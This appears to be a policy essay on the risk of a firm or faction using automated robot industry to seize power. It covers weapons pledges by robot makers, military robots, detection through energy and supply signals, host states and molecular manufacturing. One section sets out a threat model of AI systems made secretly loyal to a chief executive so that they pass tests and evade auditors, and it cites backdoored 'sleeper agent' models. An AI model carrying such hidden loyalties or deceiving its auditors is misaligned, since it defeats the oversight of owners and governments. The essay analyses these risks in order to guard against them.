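In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so (Axios, *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022). They also promised to review how customers intended to use the robots "when possible". The Independent reported that the companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. According to Fortune (2022), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the pledge did not rule out future cooperation. Fortune also noted that Boston Dynamics had won a contract of nearly $10 million from the Pentagon's research agency in 2012.

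In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a Unitree robot dog in a military exercise, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* reports that the dog carried a gun, that Unitree denied selling to the military, and that nobody outside knew how the army had obtained it. Unitree's Go2 model cost as little as $1,600 at the time, so anyone could have bought one and passed it on. Kharon adds that new Chinese rules restrict what people can publish about the armed forces, so Unitree might not be allowed to say what it knew.

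In *China's War Wolves*, Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) found from public tenders that Chinese military institutions have since sought robot-dog services through firms including Unitree. In *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, Younten (2026) documents four-legged robots, including an armed type, in all the major ground formations of the Chinese command that faces India.

Boston Dynamics has come closer to keeping the promise. *Boston Dynamics* (Van Houten, 2026) reports that the company still stresses its commitment not to arm its robots. It does sell to armed forces. In testimony to the US Congress, Fiorillo (2026) cited its contract to supply the Dutch defence ministry with its robot dog, Spot. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the company had been considering a deal involving flash-bang grenades but dropped it after employees objected. But Boston Dynamics belongs to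 the Hyundai group, which also includes Hyundai Rotem, a company developing a walking robot that combines with unmanned weapons. Connolly, writing for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes a press release that describes a different Hyundai Rotem military robot as "based on Spot".

The pledge therefore did little to control what happened to a robot after its sale, or to a design within a larger group. Employees stopped the grenade deal. A company staffed mostly by AI would lack that check unless someone had trained the AI to object.

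### Humanoids for armies

Armies are also trying out humanoids, though in small numbers. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents and found a May 2025 tender for one humanoid and a June 2026 budget of about $300,000 for a system to collect training data. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, advertises a humanoid for sentry duty and reconnaissance that a person can operate remotely. Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit had an armed humanoid.

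The US Army started a competition for military humanoids in 2025, with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. In October 2026, Terrill judged in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that mass production was still a long way off.

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, is the clearest example of a company developing one robot for both civilian and military use. It leases its Phantom humanoid to manufacturers for $100,000 a year and has tested it with the US Air Force and in Ukraine. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* reports that it trains robots for war zones partly on data from warehouses and shipyards. If that works, factory experience would be useful to the military. The company has little of that experience so far. It had deployed about ten robots by September 2026, although it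 once aimed to build 10,000 by the end of the year. 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* reports that the company's $24 million of Pentagon contracts pay for research and testing, not bulk purchases, and that a person has to confirm any use of weapons.

### Machines that stay loyal to their maker

A company might not need to convert its factories if it secretly controlled the machines it had sold. Forethought says an AI system has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve its owner but follows a hidden agenda for someone else. In its account, a chief executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI that obeys only him. He tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation then does the same to the next. The systems pass their tests, customers and armed forces install them, and they appear to work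 normally until he gives an order.

Suppose a firm keeps 10,000 robots in its own factories and has sold a million others that run on its software. If the sold robots were secretly loyal to the firm, a state that counted only the firm's own machines would miss 99% of the robots the firm could command. A manufacturer's control over software may therefore matter more than its number of factories.

Even without a hidden loyalty, remote access can leave a machine's owner or holder without full control of it. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and the thieves later found that someone had locked the machines remotely. In 2025 security researchers reported that Unitree had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with a remote-access service that let anyone with the right key control those that were online.

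Researchers have also built hidden behaviour into language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Forethought cites, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and later safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Forethought says such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that installing it in a prominent AI system today would take so much technical work that someone would notice. The risk grows if AI does the development work and few people see that work.

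Buyers can partly protect themselves by keeping robots off the internet, refusing updates or buying from several makers. An arm bolted to a factory floor is also not much use to a plotter. Buying from several makers would help little, though, if they all used AI from the same company. Forethought also warns that systems from one developer may share weaknesses, so an intruder could take over many robots at once without their maker's help.

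### What an industry shows as it grows

Forethought writes that building a large military force today is slow and visible. AI could remove the need for most of the people involved, but not for power lines, lorries and suppliers. A rough calculation shows how conspicuous these would become.

The table starts from the $1 billion seed used earlier and assumes one doubling a year. Together, American factories have $5.4 trillion of assets, draw roughly 100 gigawatts of electricity on average and employ nearly 13 million people, or about 20 megawatts and 2,400 people per $1 billion of assets. The staff row assumes that people still do one task in twenty. The other rows assume that equipment costs $10 a kilogram, a lorry carries 20 tonnes, closure is 95% by value, and solar farms need as much land per megawatt as in the earlier example of a 100-megawatt factory.

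| | Seed | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Years since the start | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| Average electricity use | 20 MW | 200 MW | 2 GW | 20 GW |
| Land, if it runs on solar power | 5 km² | 50 km² | 500 km² | 5,000 km² |
| Lorry loads of new equipment a day | 14 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Imported parts a year | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
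| Staff | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and factories that ran day and night would use more power than the table shows. The lorry-load figures leave out ore, fuel and waste.

At its starting size, the industry looks like any medium-sized factory. At ten times that size, it uses 200 megawatts, four times the threshold US federal regulators suggested for classifying a customer as a large load, so a utility or gas supplier would know about it. At 100 times, it needs about four times the capacity of the trailer-mounted turbines that the NAACP sued xAI over. At 1,000 times, it uses more electricity than New York State. If it ran on gas instead of solar power at that size, it would use about a twentieth of US gas consumption.

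Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat. Satellites that measure surface temperature can detect warm roofs and cooling water, but they can't distinguish a robot factory from a data centre that uses the same power. Dividing the work among many sites would make each one less noticeable, but the industry's total orders would still appear in the books of the few firms that make transformers, reducers and machine tools. If some sites were abroad, each government would have only part of the evidence.

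At one doubling a year, the industry would take more than six and a half years to grow from ten times its starting size to 1,000 times, so outsiders would have years to notice. If it doubled every two months, the same growth would take 13 months, and annual accounts and surveys would be almost useless for detecting it.

### Growth is not intent

An honest manufacturer with a popular robot would show every sign in the table. Reinvesting everything and selling little is the quickest way to grow a self-replicating industry for profit, though it might look suspicious in an ordinary company.

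Purchases of explosives, military radios or test-range time would be stronger evidence of conversion to weapons, because a maker of warehouse robots needs none of them. But defence contractors do need them, and governments are now paying robot makers to become defence contractors. A company with a contract like Foundation's would have a good reason for almost any purchase that would otherwise stand out.

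False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one growing manufacturer in 1,000 is planning to seize power, and a test catches 90% of plotters but flags 5% of honest firms. Among 1,000 firms, the test would flag about 50 honest ones and probably the plotter, so about one flagged firm in 56 would be guilty. False alarms matter less for the largest firms, because perhaps a handful would ever reach 100 times the seed, and a government could inspect all of them without first suspecting any.

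### Licences, customer checks and audits

Forethought proposes that governments judge machinery by what it could make rather than by what its owner intends. An automated factory for general-purpose drones or robots would need close oversight if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch it to weapons. This would cover owners who have innocent intentions at first and change their minds late. The rule may be too broad, because almost any good robot factory might qualify. A size threshold would help, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. Under it, inspectors visit civilian chemical plants that handle listed chemicals or exceed set quantities. The precedent is only partial, because general-purpose robots have no equivalent of a dangerous chemical that regulators could list.

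Existing rules mostly deal with foreigners. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters on national security grounds, according to Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). A robot counts as foreign if domestic components make up 65% or less of its cost, and that threshold rises to 75% in 2029. The ban reduces China's control over American robots but doesn't limit an American maker's control over them, and it leaves buyers with fewer suppliers.

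China will require export licences from 29 December 2026 for some legged and wheeled robots, and for parts such as advanced hands. The criteria for legged robots include a weight of at least 80 kg and a speed of at least 20 km/h. *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* reports that the rules would probably not cover most two-legged humanoids or many of Unitree's smaller models. The criteria also apply to each robot individually and don't account for quantity, although a million weak robots may matter more than a hundred strong ones.

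Customer checks failed to keep Unitree's robots out of military exercises and DJI's drones out of the war in Ukraine. Better checks might slow small buyers, but when a product is cheap and common, people can avoid the checks by buying it resold. Customer checks also don't protect against a manufacturer that is itself the threat.

Auditors can look for secret loyalties directly. Forethought wants independent auditors to inspect the AI model's internals, its training data, and the code that produced it, including that code's change history. Companies would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had altered it. But the company may have much better AI than its auditors, and if they borrow the company's AI, that AI may itself be disloyal. A fingerprint taken after someone inserted a loyalty would only confirm that the disloyal model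 hadn't changed since. Each update also changes the fingerprint, so auditors would have to examine every new version before robots received it.

Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation, and it wants similar safeguards for any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force. Whoever held a switch that can stop a million robots could also shut down much of a country's industry, so no single official or company could safely control it. Forethought wants legislatures to share oversight because oversight by the executive alone would be useless against a faction led by the head of state.

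## Host states and permissive jurisdictions

Licences and audits cover only the factories in countries that adopt them, so a group blocked in one country could try to build in another. Binder doubts that governments could agree to hold back. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so even if the largest powers refused, "Someone would say yes." A private buildup would also need machines, parts and protection, not only permission.

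### What a host can give

| What the group needs | What a willing host can do | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Grant both by decree | Bind the next government |
| Power | Set aside gas, grid capacity or desert for solar farms | Make turbines, transformers or panels |
| Diplomatic cover | Refuse foreign inspections and extradition requests | Make other countries keep trading with it |
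| AI chips | Help pay for them | Make them, or get the best ones without American consent |
| Machine tools and reducers | Waive import duties | Make them in quantity |
| Refined minerals | Offer its own ore | Refine most of them |
| Defence | Guard the site | Hold off a great power |

Small hosts also run out of capacity. Suppose a $1 billion industry in Honduras doubled every year and made half of its new equipment itself. In its sixth year it would import $16 billion of equipment, about as much as Honduras now imports in total. If it used 20 megawatts per $1 billion, as American factories do, it would need about 2 gigawatts when it reached $100 billion, which is roughly Honduras's current peak demand.

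### A rocket company in Zaire and Libya

OTRAG, a West German company that the engineer Lutz Kayser founded in 1974, wanted to launch satellites cheaply. According to Reason's *African Deception* (1978), an article sympathetic to the company, about 600 private investors put in $26 million. Kayser built rockets by bundling identical modules made from steel pipeline tubes, valves from the chemical industry and Volkswagen windscreen-wiper motors. He needed a large, empty test range, and in March 1976 he leased one in Zaire until 2000.

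The lease gave OTRAG the right to take any measures it thought necessary for "full and complete power in the territory". Its staff were exempt from Zairian law. The government promised to remove residents on request and to close the airspace to everyone but itself and the company. In return, President Mobutu would get a free reconnaissance satellite, a discount on later launches and a share of revenue. *Reason* gives 100,000 square kilometres and 5% of launch revenue, or about $6 million a year, while *Jeune Afrique*, in an article translated in JPRS's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (1979), a US government series, gives 160,000 square kilometres and $37.5 million a year plus a percentage. According to *Reason*, the generosity was unsurprising because Mobutu was close to bankruptcy and had hostile neighbours.

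OTRAG launched its first rocket from Zaire in May 1977. Two Soviet satellites passed over the site that July, and a Paris magazine published the lease in August. By May 1978 the US Secretary of State had asked for an assessment of the company's activities, and the director of central intelligence sent him one with an alleged copy of the lease (CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978)). The Soviet Union and East Germany claimed that West Germany was using the company to evade the treaties that limited its missiles. According to JPRS, Angola asked the rebels who invaded Zaire from Angolan territory in 1978 to make OTRAG's base a priority target, but they didn't reach it.

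The evidence for a missile programme in Zaire was thin. A satellite analyst at a Stockholm peace research institute told the *Observer* that the Soviet pictures would have shown nothing resembling a military rocket. *Reason* added that OTRAG's fuel, diesel oil and nitric acid, couldn't stay in the tanks for long, so crews would have to fill each rocket just before launch, where satellites could see it. Neighbouring governments reacted anyway, because a cheap rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a bomb.

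OTRAG suspended its tests in August 1978, and Zaire cancelled the lease the following spring. Angola had made removing the company a condition of reconciliation, and Bonn had reportedly offered Mobutu more development aid if he expelled it. The lease lasted three of its 24 years. An industry that doubled every year would have grown eightfold in that time.

Kayser had started looking for other hosts before Zaire cancelled the lease. Brazil turned him down. The magazine *Stern*, in an article translated in JPRS's *Near East/North Africa Report* (1981), reports that he also tried Indonesia and offered Syria a missile factory for $714 million. Syria couldn't afford it, but Libya could. Libyan envoys visited the site in Zaire in July 1978, and early in 1979 Libya paid OTRAG $1.5 million to move and buy new material. *Stern* alleges that a secret agreement of January 1980 set aside $1.5 billion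 over five years and included rockets able to carry nuclear warheads. OTRAG denied selling military equipment. In March 1981 it launched a rocket from a Saharan oasis.

Libya, the second host, had more control than the first. *German rocketmaker halts operations in Libya* (The Christian Science Monitor) cites Western intelligence reports that Libyan officers ran much of OTRAG's operation. West German pressure made the company withdraw in 1981, but some of its engineers stayed (Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*). Libya reportedly confiscated the remaining equipment but lacked the parts and knowledge to continue. OTRAG never put a satellite into orbit.

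*The dictator's rocketeer* (2025) concludes that government opposition did as much as technical shortcomings to stop OTRAG. Reason reports that the company made everything in Stuttgart and only assembled and launched rockets in Zaire. This made it especially easy to stop, because the West German government had authority over its factory, staff and investors wherever the launch pad was. A firm that moved its factories abroad would be harder to reach, but governments might still reach its suppliers. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) says that the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement to restrict missile exports, directly addressed the kind of risk OTRAG had posed.

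### Próspera

Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán. An American company funded by venture capitalists developed it and holds a veto in its governing council. The zone sets its own taxes and most of its business rules. In 2024 it had about 2,000 people, and it hosts offices, clinics and homes rather than heavy industry.

Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an earlier law on private cities in 2012, before Próspera existed. Congress dismissed four of the judges that December and passed a revised law in 2013. In 2022 a new government came to power promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law unanimously. Próspera stayed, arguing that the law and investment treaties guaranteed its rights for 50 years. It took Honduras to a World Bank arbitration tribunal and claimed about $10.8 billion, close to a third of the country's yearly output. Honduras withdrew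 from the arbitration system in 2024, though withdrawal doesn't end cases already begun. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional.

In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to local courts first. In January 2026 a president from the party that created the zones took office.

The treaty gives Próspera protection that OTRAG lacked, because a large claim makes expulsion expensive. But a tribunal that can award money years later can't make police let lorries through a gate or order a utility to supply power. For an industry that depended on doubling every year, compensation would be a poor substitute for a closed site. Próspera may also have survived four years of official hostility partly because it is small and does little that other governments have reason to fear.

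### AI campuses in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are much stronger hosts. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover ten square miles and draw up to 5 gigawatts. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building it, and OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt. The full 5 gigawatts could run about $250 billion of factories, roughly equal to the private assets of the American aircraft, missile and shipbuilding industries. The UAE can provide land, gas, money and quick permits.

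The United Arab Emirates can't provide the chips. Since 2023 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the region. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide rule with national quotas. Its successor dropped the rule in May 2025 in favour of deals with individual governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The wider bargain reserved most of the Emirates' chips for American cloud companies and committed the country to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment to win Microsoft's investment in 2024.

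If each processor performs as Binder assumes, 35,000 of them could run about 130,000 robots around the clock, and newer chips could run more. But an industry that doubled its robots every year would soon need more processors and another licence. Washington can therefore limit growth in Abu Dhabi by refusing a licence, without any authority over the site.

A Gulf government also can't guarantee the site's safety. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

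### The bargain between host and group

A foreign company has the most bargaining power before it has built anything, when it can still go elsewhere. Once it has invested in a mine or a refinery, the host state can raise taxes or take the property. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in 1971, and oil companies soon experienced it. By 1980, Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of Aramco from its American shareholders.

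Fast growth can give a host a reason to delay seizing the factories. Suppose they are worth V and would otherwise double every year, but the host takes a tenth of the new equipment as tax. If it seizes everything now, it gets V. If it waits three years, the factories will be worth 6.9V and it will have collected another 0.65V in tax, for a total of about 7.5V. Waiting is better for the host as long as it can still seize the factories later. A ruler who expected to lose office next year would have less reason to wait, as would one who feared the group was becoming too strong to evict.

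The group could make seizure less attractive by keeping its AI on servers abroad, so that the factories would stop if the host took them. It would then depend on the country with the servers instead. Similarly, an industry with full closure, which makes all its own parts, is less vulnerable to foreign suppliers but more valuable to a host that seizes it, because the host could keep it running without those suppliers.

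If the host waits too long, the group may come to dominate it instead. The best-known example is the English East India Company, which received a royal charter in 1600 and traded in India with the permission of Indian rulers for a century and a half. In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted its trade in Bengal from customs duties, and disputes over that privilege and the company's forts led to war with Bengal's ruler. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 company troops defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, mainly because one of the opposing commanders had agreed to change sides. The company put him on the throne. In 1765 it obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it used the money to hire more soldiers. Its army grew to about 200,000 by the early 1800s, doubling roughly every eight years.

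The East India Company had advantages that a robot builder might not have. The Mughal empire was breaking up, Indian bankers financed the company's side, and the British navy kept French rivals away. A group with armed robots would not need local soldiers, as the company did, but it would probably need a patron just as much. The company's patron, the British state, eventually took it over. Parliament lent the company money in 1773 in return for some control, increased that control in 1784, and transferred its territory to the Crown in 1858.

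Britain tolerated the company's conduct for so long partly because the company was useful against other powers. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) describes the same pattern in space, where governments hesitate to restrain their leading firms for fear of falling behind competitors. It argues that chartered companies show how harmful this leniency becomes, and that firms working where the law is unclear tend to acquire state-like powers. It therefore recommends writing the rules early, the opposite of what a host would do by signing a lease like Zaire's.

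### What outsiders can do to a host

Other governments can act against the host, the group or its suppliers. Export controls are the most precise tool. The United States claims authority under its foreign direct product rule over goods made abroad with certain American technology, including nearly every advanced chip. China has similar leverage over rare earths and many robot parts. A host that lost access to both countries would have almost no suppliers left.

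A host that lost access to only one of two suppliers could turn to the other, and smuggling also weakens export controls. Since 2022 Russia has kept importing restricted chips and machine tools through third countries, and it has raised its output of missiles and shells. Controls that only raise prices slow a growing industry without stopping it, so export controls work best on goods with few makers, such as leading AI chips, and worst on widely made goods such as motors and steel.

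Sanctions can also freeze the host's reserves and bar its banks from dollar payments. They cost the countries that impose them money too, and that cost can be high if the host exports oil or gas. Rewards may work better on a poor host. West Germany appears to have persuaded Mobutu with development aid, which probably cost it less than years of sanctions would have.

Military force is the last resort. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Factories are large and can't move, so they are easier targets than buried enrichment plants. But few governments would bomb civilian robot factories in a country that hadn't attacked anyone, especially if the host had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. By the time the danger was clear, the factories might be making air defences.

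### Permission and supply

The cases support Binder's view that companies can find willing host states. OTRAG had found a second host by about the time it lost its first, Honduras changed its law to allow private zones after its own court objected, and the Gulf states compete for data centres. But permission can be temporary or come with conditions. Zaire's lasted three years and Honduras's nine, and Libya's came with Libyan officers.

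These examples give much less support to the idea that a country willing to permit a buildup could also supply it. OTRAG's rockets came from Stuttgart, and the Gulf's chips come from American companies and factories in Taiwan. Binder, however, is describing a world in which automated production is already well understood. He assumes that a permissive country could import or develop the robots and AI, and points out that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. If one complete, automated set of factories and mines reached such a country, the host would need few outside suppliers, and the rest of the world would have trouble stopping it. Until then, the host must buy from countries that may have refused to permit the buildup.

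A very rich firm would have to choose between a host that could supply it and one it could dominate. The United States, China, Japan and Germany could supply much of what it needed, but their governments are strong enough to stop a firm from outgrowing them. China could supply more than any other country, but a foreign company there would depend on Beijing for permits, parts and power. A country weak enough for the firm to dominate would have to import nearly everything the firm needed. The firm could escape this choice only by reaching high closure while a host still tolerated it. A small workshop group needs a host less, because it can work legally almost anywhere until it grows, and a faction inside a government already has a host.

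## Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the main proposal for how a group might make everything from natural gas and electricity, which would leave it much less dependent on suppliers or on a host that tolerated it. Its machines would build products, including more such machines, by putting reactive molecules in chosen positions. In the strongest version, a few people with a device the size of a desktop printer would never need a mine, a steelworks or a chip plant.

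Ordinary industry moves atoms in bulk. A furnace or chemical reactor mixes them and relies on heat and chance to make them meet. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, describes this as handling atoms "in unruly herds" in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), an updated edition of his 1986 book. In 1981 he proposed machines that would bring a molecule to one exact spot and make it react there. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, explains in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* that he named these machines assemblers in the 1986 book and analysed them in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992).

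### From assemblers to desktop factories

In mechanosynthesis, an assembler's arm would hold a reactive molecule in a tool at its tip. A computer would steer the tool to one site on the workpiece, where the molecule would bond, and the arm would then withdraw to collect another.

In an example from Drexler's 1986 book that Freitas and Merkle quote, an assembler consists of about a billion atoms and places a million a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion in that time. Drexler correctly says the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so reaching a tonne takes about 65 doublings, or 18 hours.

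These replicators float in a special chemical bath, so whoever supplies the bath does part of the manufacturing. Drexler later preferred a fixed desktop factory. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, its main input would be a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas or propane, with traces of elements such as nitrogen or silicon. It would also need electricity and cooling. The smallest devices would join molecules into blocks, and successively larger devices would join those into larger blocks. If each device joined a thousand pieces, ten stages would be enough to build a car from molecules.

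### Why smaller machines should copy faster

Drexler argues that a smaller robot arm can handle more material for its weight. An arm that moves at one metre a second and travels one metre for each job does one job a second. An arm a millionth of the length, moving at the same speed, travels a micrometre for each job and does a million jobs a second. The small arm and each part it places weigh 10¹⁸ times less, so it handles a million times as much material for its weight. The argument appears in an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

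On this reasoning, copying time shrinks in proportion to length, or to the cube root of mass. Feynman's metal shed relied on the same rule. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them only designs, and found that a fourth root fits better. Their trendline is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M in kilograms. The table compares it with several designs.

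| Replicator | Mass | Time on the trendline | Time in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's billion-atom assembler | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxon" | 20 kg | 1.2 years | 140 days |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's interstellar probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

The three large designs miss the line by factors of three to ten in the table, though Freitas and Merkle describe them as close to it. The gap looks small on the chart only because the chart covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude of mass. The line mainly describes living things, and Freitas and Merkle say nobody has fully investigated whether it applies to machines. An assembler they designed would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than an organism of its size.

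They also point out that replication time depends on more than size, since the Lego robot copies itself far faster than the line predicts. The scaling argument is a good reason to expect small machines to work fast, if they work at all.

### From one gram to a million tonnes

Growing from one gram to a million tonnes (10¹² grams) takes about 40 doublings (log₂ 10¹² = 39.9). That would take 40 days at one doubling a day, or 11 hours at Drexler's 1,000 seconds per doubling. In a talk at a US Energy Department workshop, Drexler (2015) tentatively suggested that a first system might produce its own weight in a day. It would double daily only if it made all its own parts, but the design in the talk uses building blocks and motors with external controls.

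At $10 a kilogram, the equipment and buildings of American manufacturing would weigh 540 million tonnes. Reaching that weight would take nine more doublings. Equipment and buildings made of a much stronger material might do the same work at a tenth of the weight, but that would save only about three doublings.

Energy, raw material and waste heat affect the speed of a buildup. A commenter on Forethought's note on the industrial explosion estimates that today's industrial equipment takes roughly 100 megajoules per kilogram to make. The table uses that figure and assumes one doubling a day and products made entirely of carbon from natural gas.

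| Day | Total weight | Average power that day | Natural gas used as material that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 kg | 0.6 kW | 0.7 kg |
| 20 | 1 tonne | 0.6 MW | 0.7 tonnes |
| 30 | 1,000 tonnes | 0.6 GW | 700 tonnes |
| 40 | 1 million tonnes | 640 GW | 730,000 tonnes |

For the first 20 days, an ordinary factory's power connection would be enough. On day 30, the site would need more power than the trailer-mounted turbines that xAI assembled in Southaven could produce. On day 40, it would need more electricity than the United States uses on average, and supplying its carbon alone would take nearly a tenth of the world's gas production. If the power supply stopped growing at one gigawatt, the site could make at most 864 tonnes a day, however fast its machines moved, and a million tonnes would take more than three years. Building its own power plants would help only to a point, because even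 Binder's lightweight solar panels would take about ten days or more to double.

If the machines used a tenth as much energy, they would reach each power level only three or four days later. Almost all of the energy would end up as heat. At one doubling a day, each kilogram of machinery would give off about a kilowatt, which a fan could remove. At one copy every 1,000 seconds, it would give off about 100 kilowatts, as much as a car engine delivers at full power, and cooling it would take about half a litre of water a second. Very short copying times are therefore plausible for a few grams of machines spread through a liquid, but much less so for tonnes packed into a building.

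### What living things show

Cells already build with molecular precision and copy themselves, so some form of molecular manufacturing is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in under ten minutes, compared with days for the duckweed and fruit flies that Shulman cited. Forethought gives more weight to animals with brains, because an industry needs machines that can do complicated things. As a cautious comparison, it uses rats, which double in about six weeks.

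MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry might grow even faster than organisms. Predators, disease and hunger would not hold it back, and it could accept a loss now for a gain many generations later, which evolution can't do. They do not claim that industry would grow this fast.

The commenter on Forethought's note thinks the comparison is misleading because most organisms eat food that other organisms have already made. Turning amino acids into more bacteria takes around one megajoule per kilogram, about a hundredth of the energy needed to turn rock into machines. Someone replied that duckweed makes its own food from air, water and sunlight and still doubles in days. The commenter answered that duckweed, which doubled in 1.3 to 4.5 days in one set of measurements, is little more than a floating leaf and absorbs dissolved minerals without breaking up rock.

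The duckweed example is a good reply for carbon, because an industry that built mainly with carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could take them from air and water, as plants do. But no cell makes steel, copper, aluminium or a silicon chip, so the example is a poor guide to the rest of industry. Drexler expects his factories to make metals and semiconductors as well as diamond, and the comparison with living things does not support the claimed speed for metals and semiconductors.

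The same commenter adds that small machines lose their advantage in cooling and taking up material once they pile up, because a heap of them has roughly the same outer surface as one large machine of the same shape. Microbes in a pond grow quickly partly because the water separates them.

### The dispute over the chemistry

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, said assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that controlling a reaction would take many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit around the atoms and too sticky to let go of them. In the letters that Baum introduces, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes already control reactions without fingers.

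Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water, so machines that relied on them couldn't make anything unstable in water, including most materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in dry machinery, where a reactive molecule would touch only the molecule it was meant to react with. He expected each device to carry out around a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1.

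Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path. He thought very few reactions would work reliably.

Drexler and Smalley mainly disagreed about the length of that list, and neither had experiments that could settle the question. Drexler needs only enough reactions to build the machine itself. If a few dozen could build stiff parts, motors and new tools, Smalley could be wrong about assemblers even if he is right about chemistry in general. Smalley's claim about water is also too broad. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis works in an electrically charged boundary region, not in water.

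That review, which Congress had requested, found molecular self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. In self-assembly, molecules drift together and settle into stable arrangements. The process cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts. The committee was more cautious about the kind of factory Drexler proposed. It said the arguments used accepted science, but nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems. Researchers could model the necessary tools on computers but could not build them. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which was right but came 54 years before the first satellite.

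Supporters received the National Academies report fairly well. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called it quite good compared with earlier reports from Washington. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, criticises Drexler's later books but thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. An early assessment for the research organisation RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh's *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, had also concluded that judging molecular manufacturing would take much more basic research.

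### The attempt to build with diamond

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes how the most direct attempt to build an assembler failed at its first step. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build with diamond and similar carbon structures, which are very stiff. The group planned to demonstrate single reactions, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

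The first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool would carry the pair to the surface, let it bond there, and then pull away. But the pair is also bonded to the tool, and in the simulations, pulling it off the surface took less energy than detaching it from the tool. A tool with silicon atoms at its tip failed every time. One with germanium failed in four out of five runs, although it always succeeded in a later simulation. Two tools could also fuse if they touched.

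Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to try the experiments. His team gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is extremely hard to image. Apparently only one group had ever managed it, and without an image nobody can tell whether the atoms are in place. The team moved to silicon and used a probe to flip a tiny mechanical switch back and forth. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

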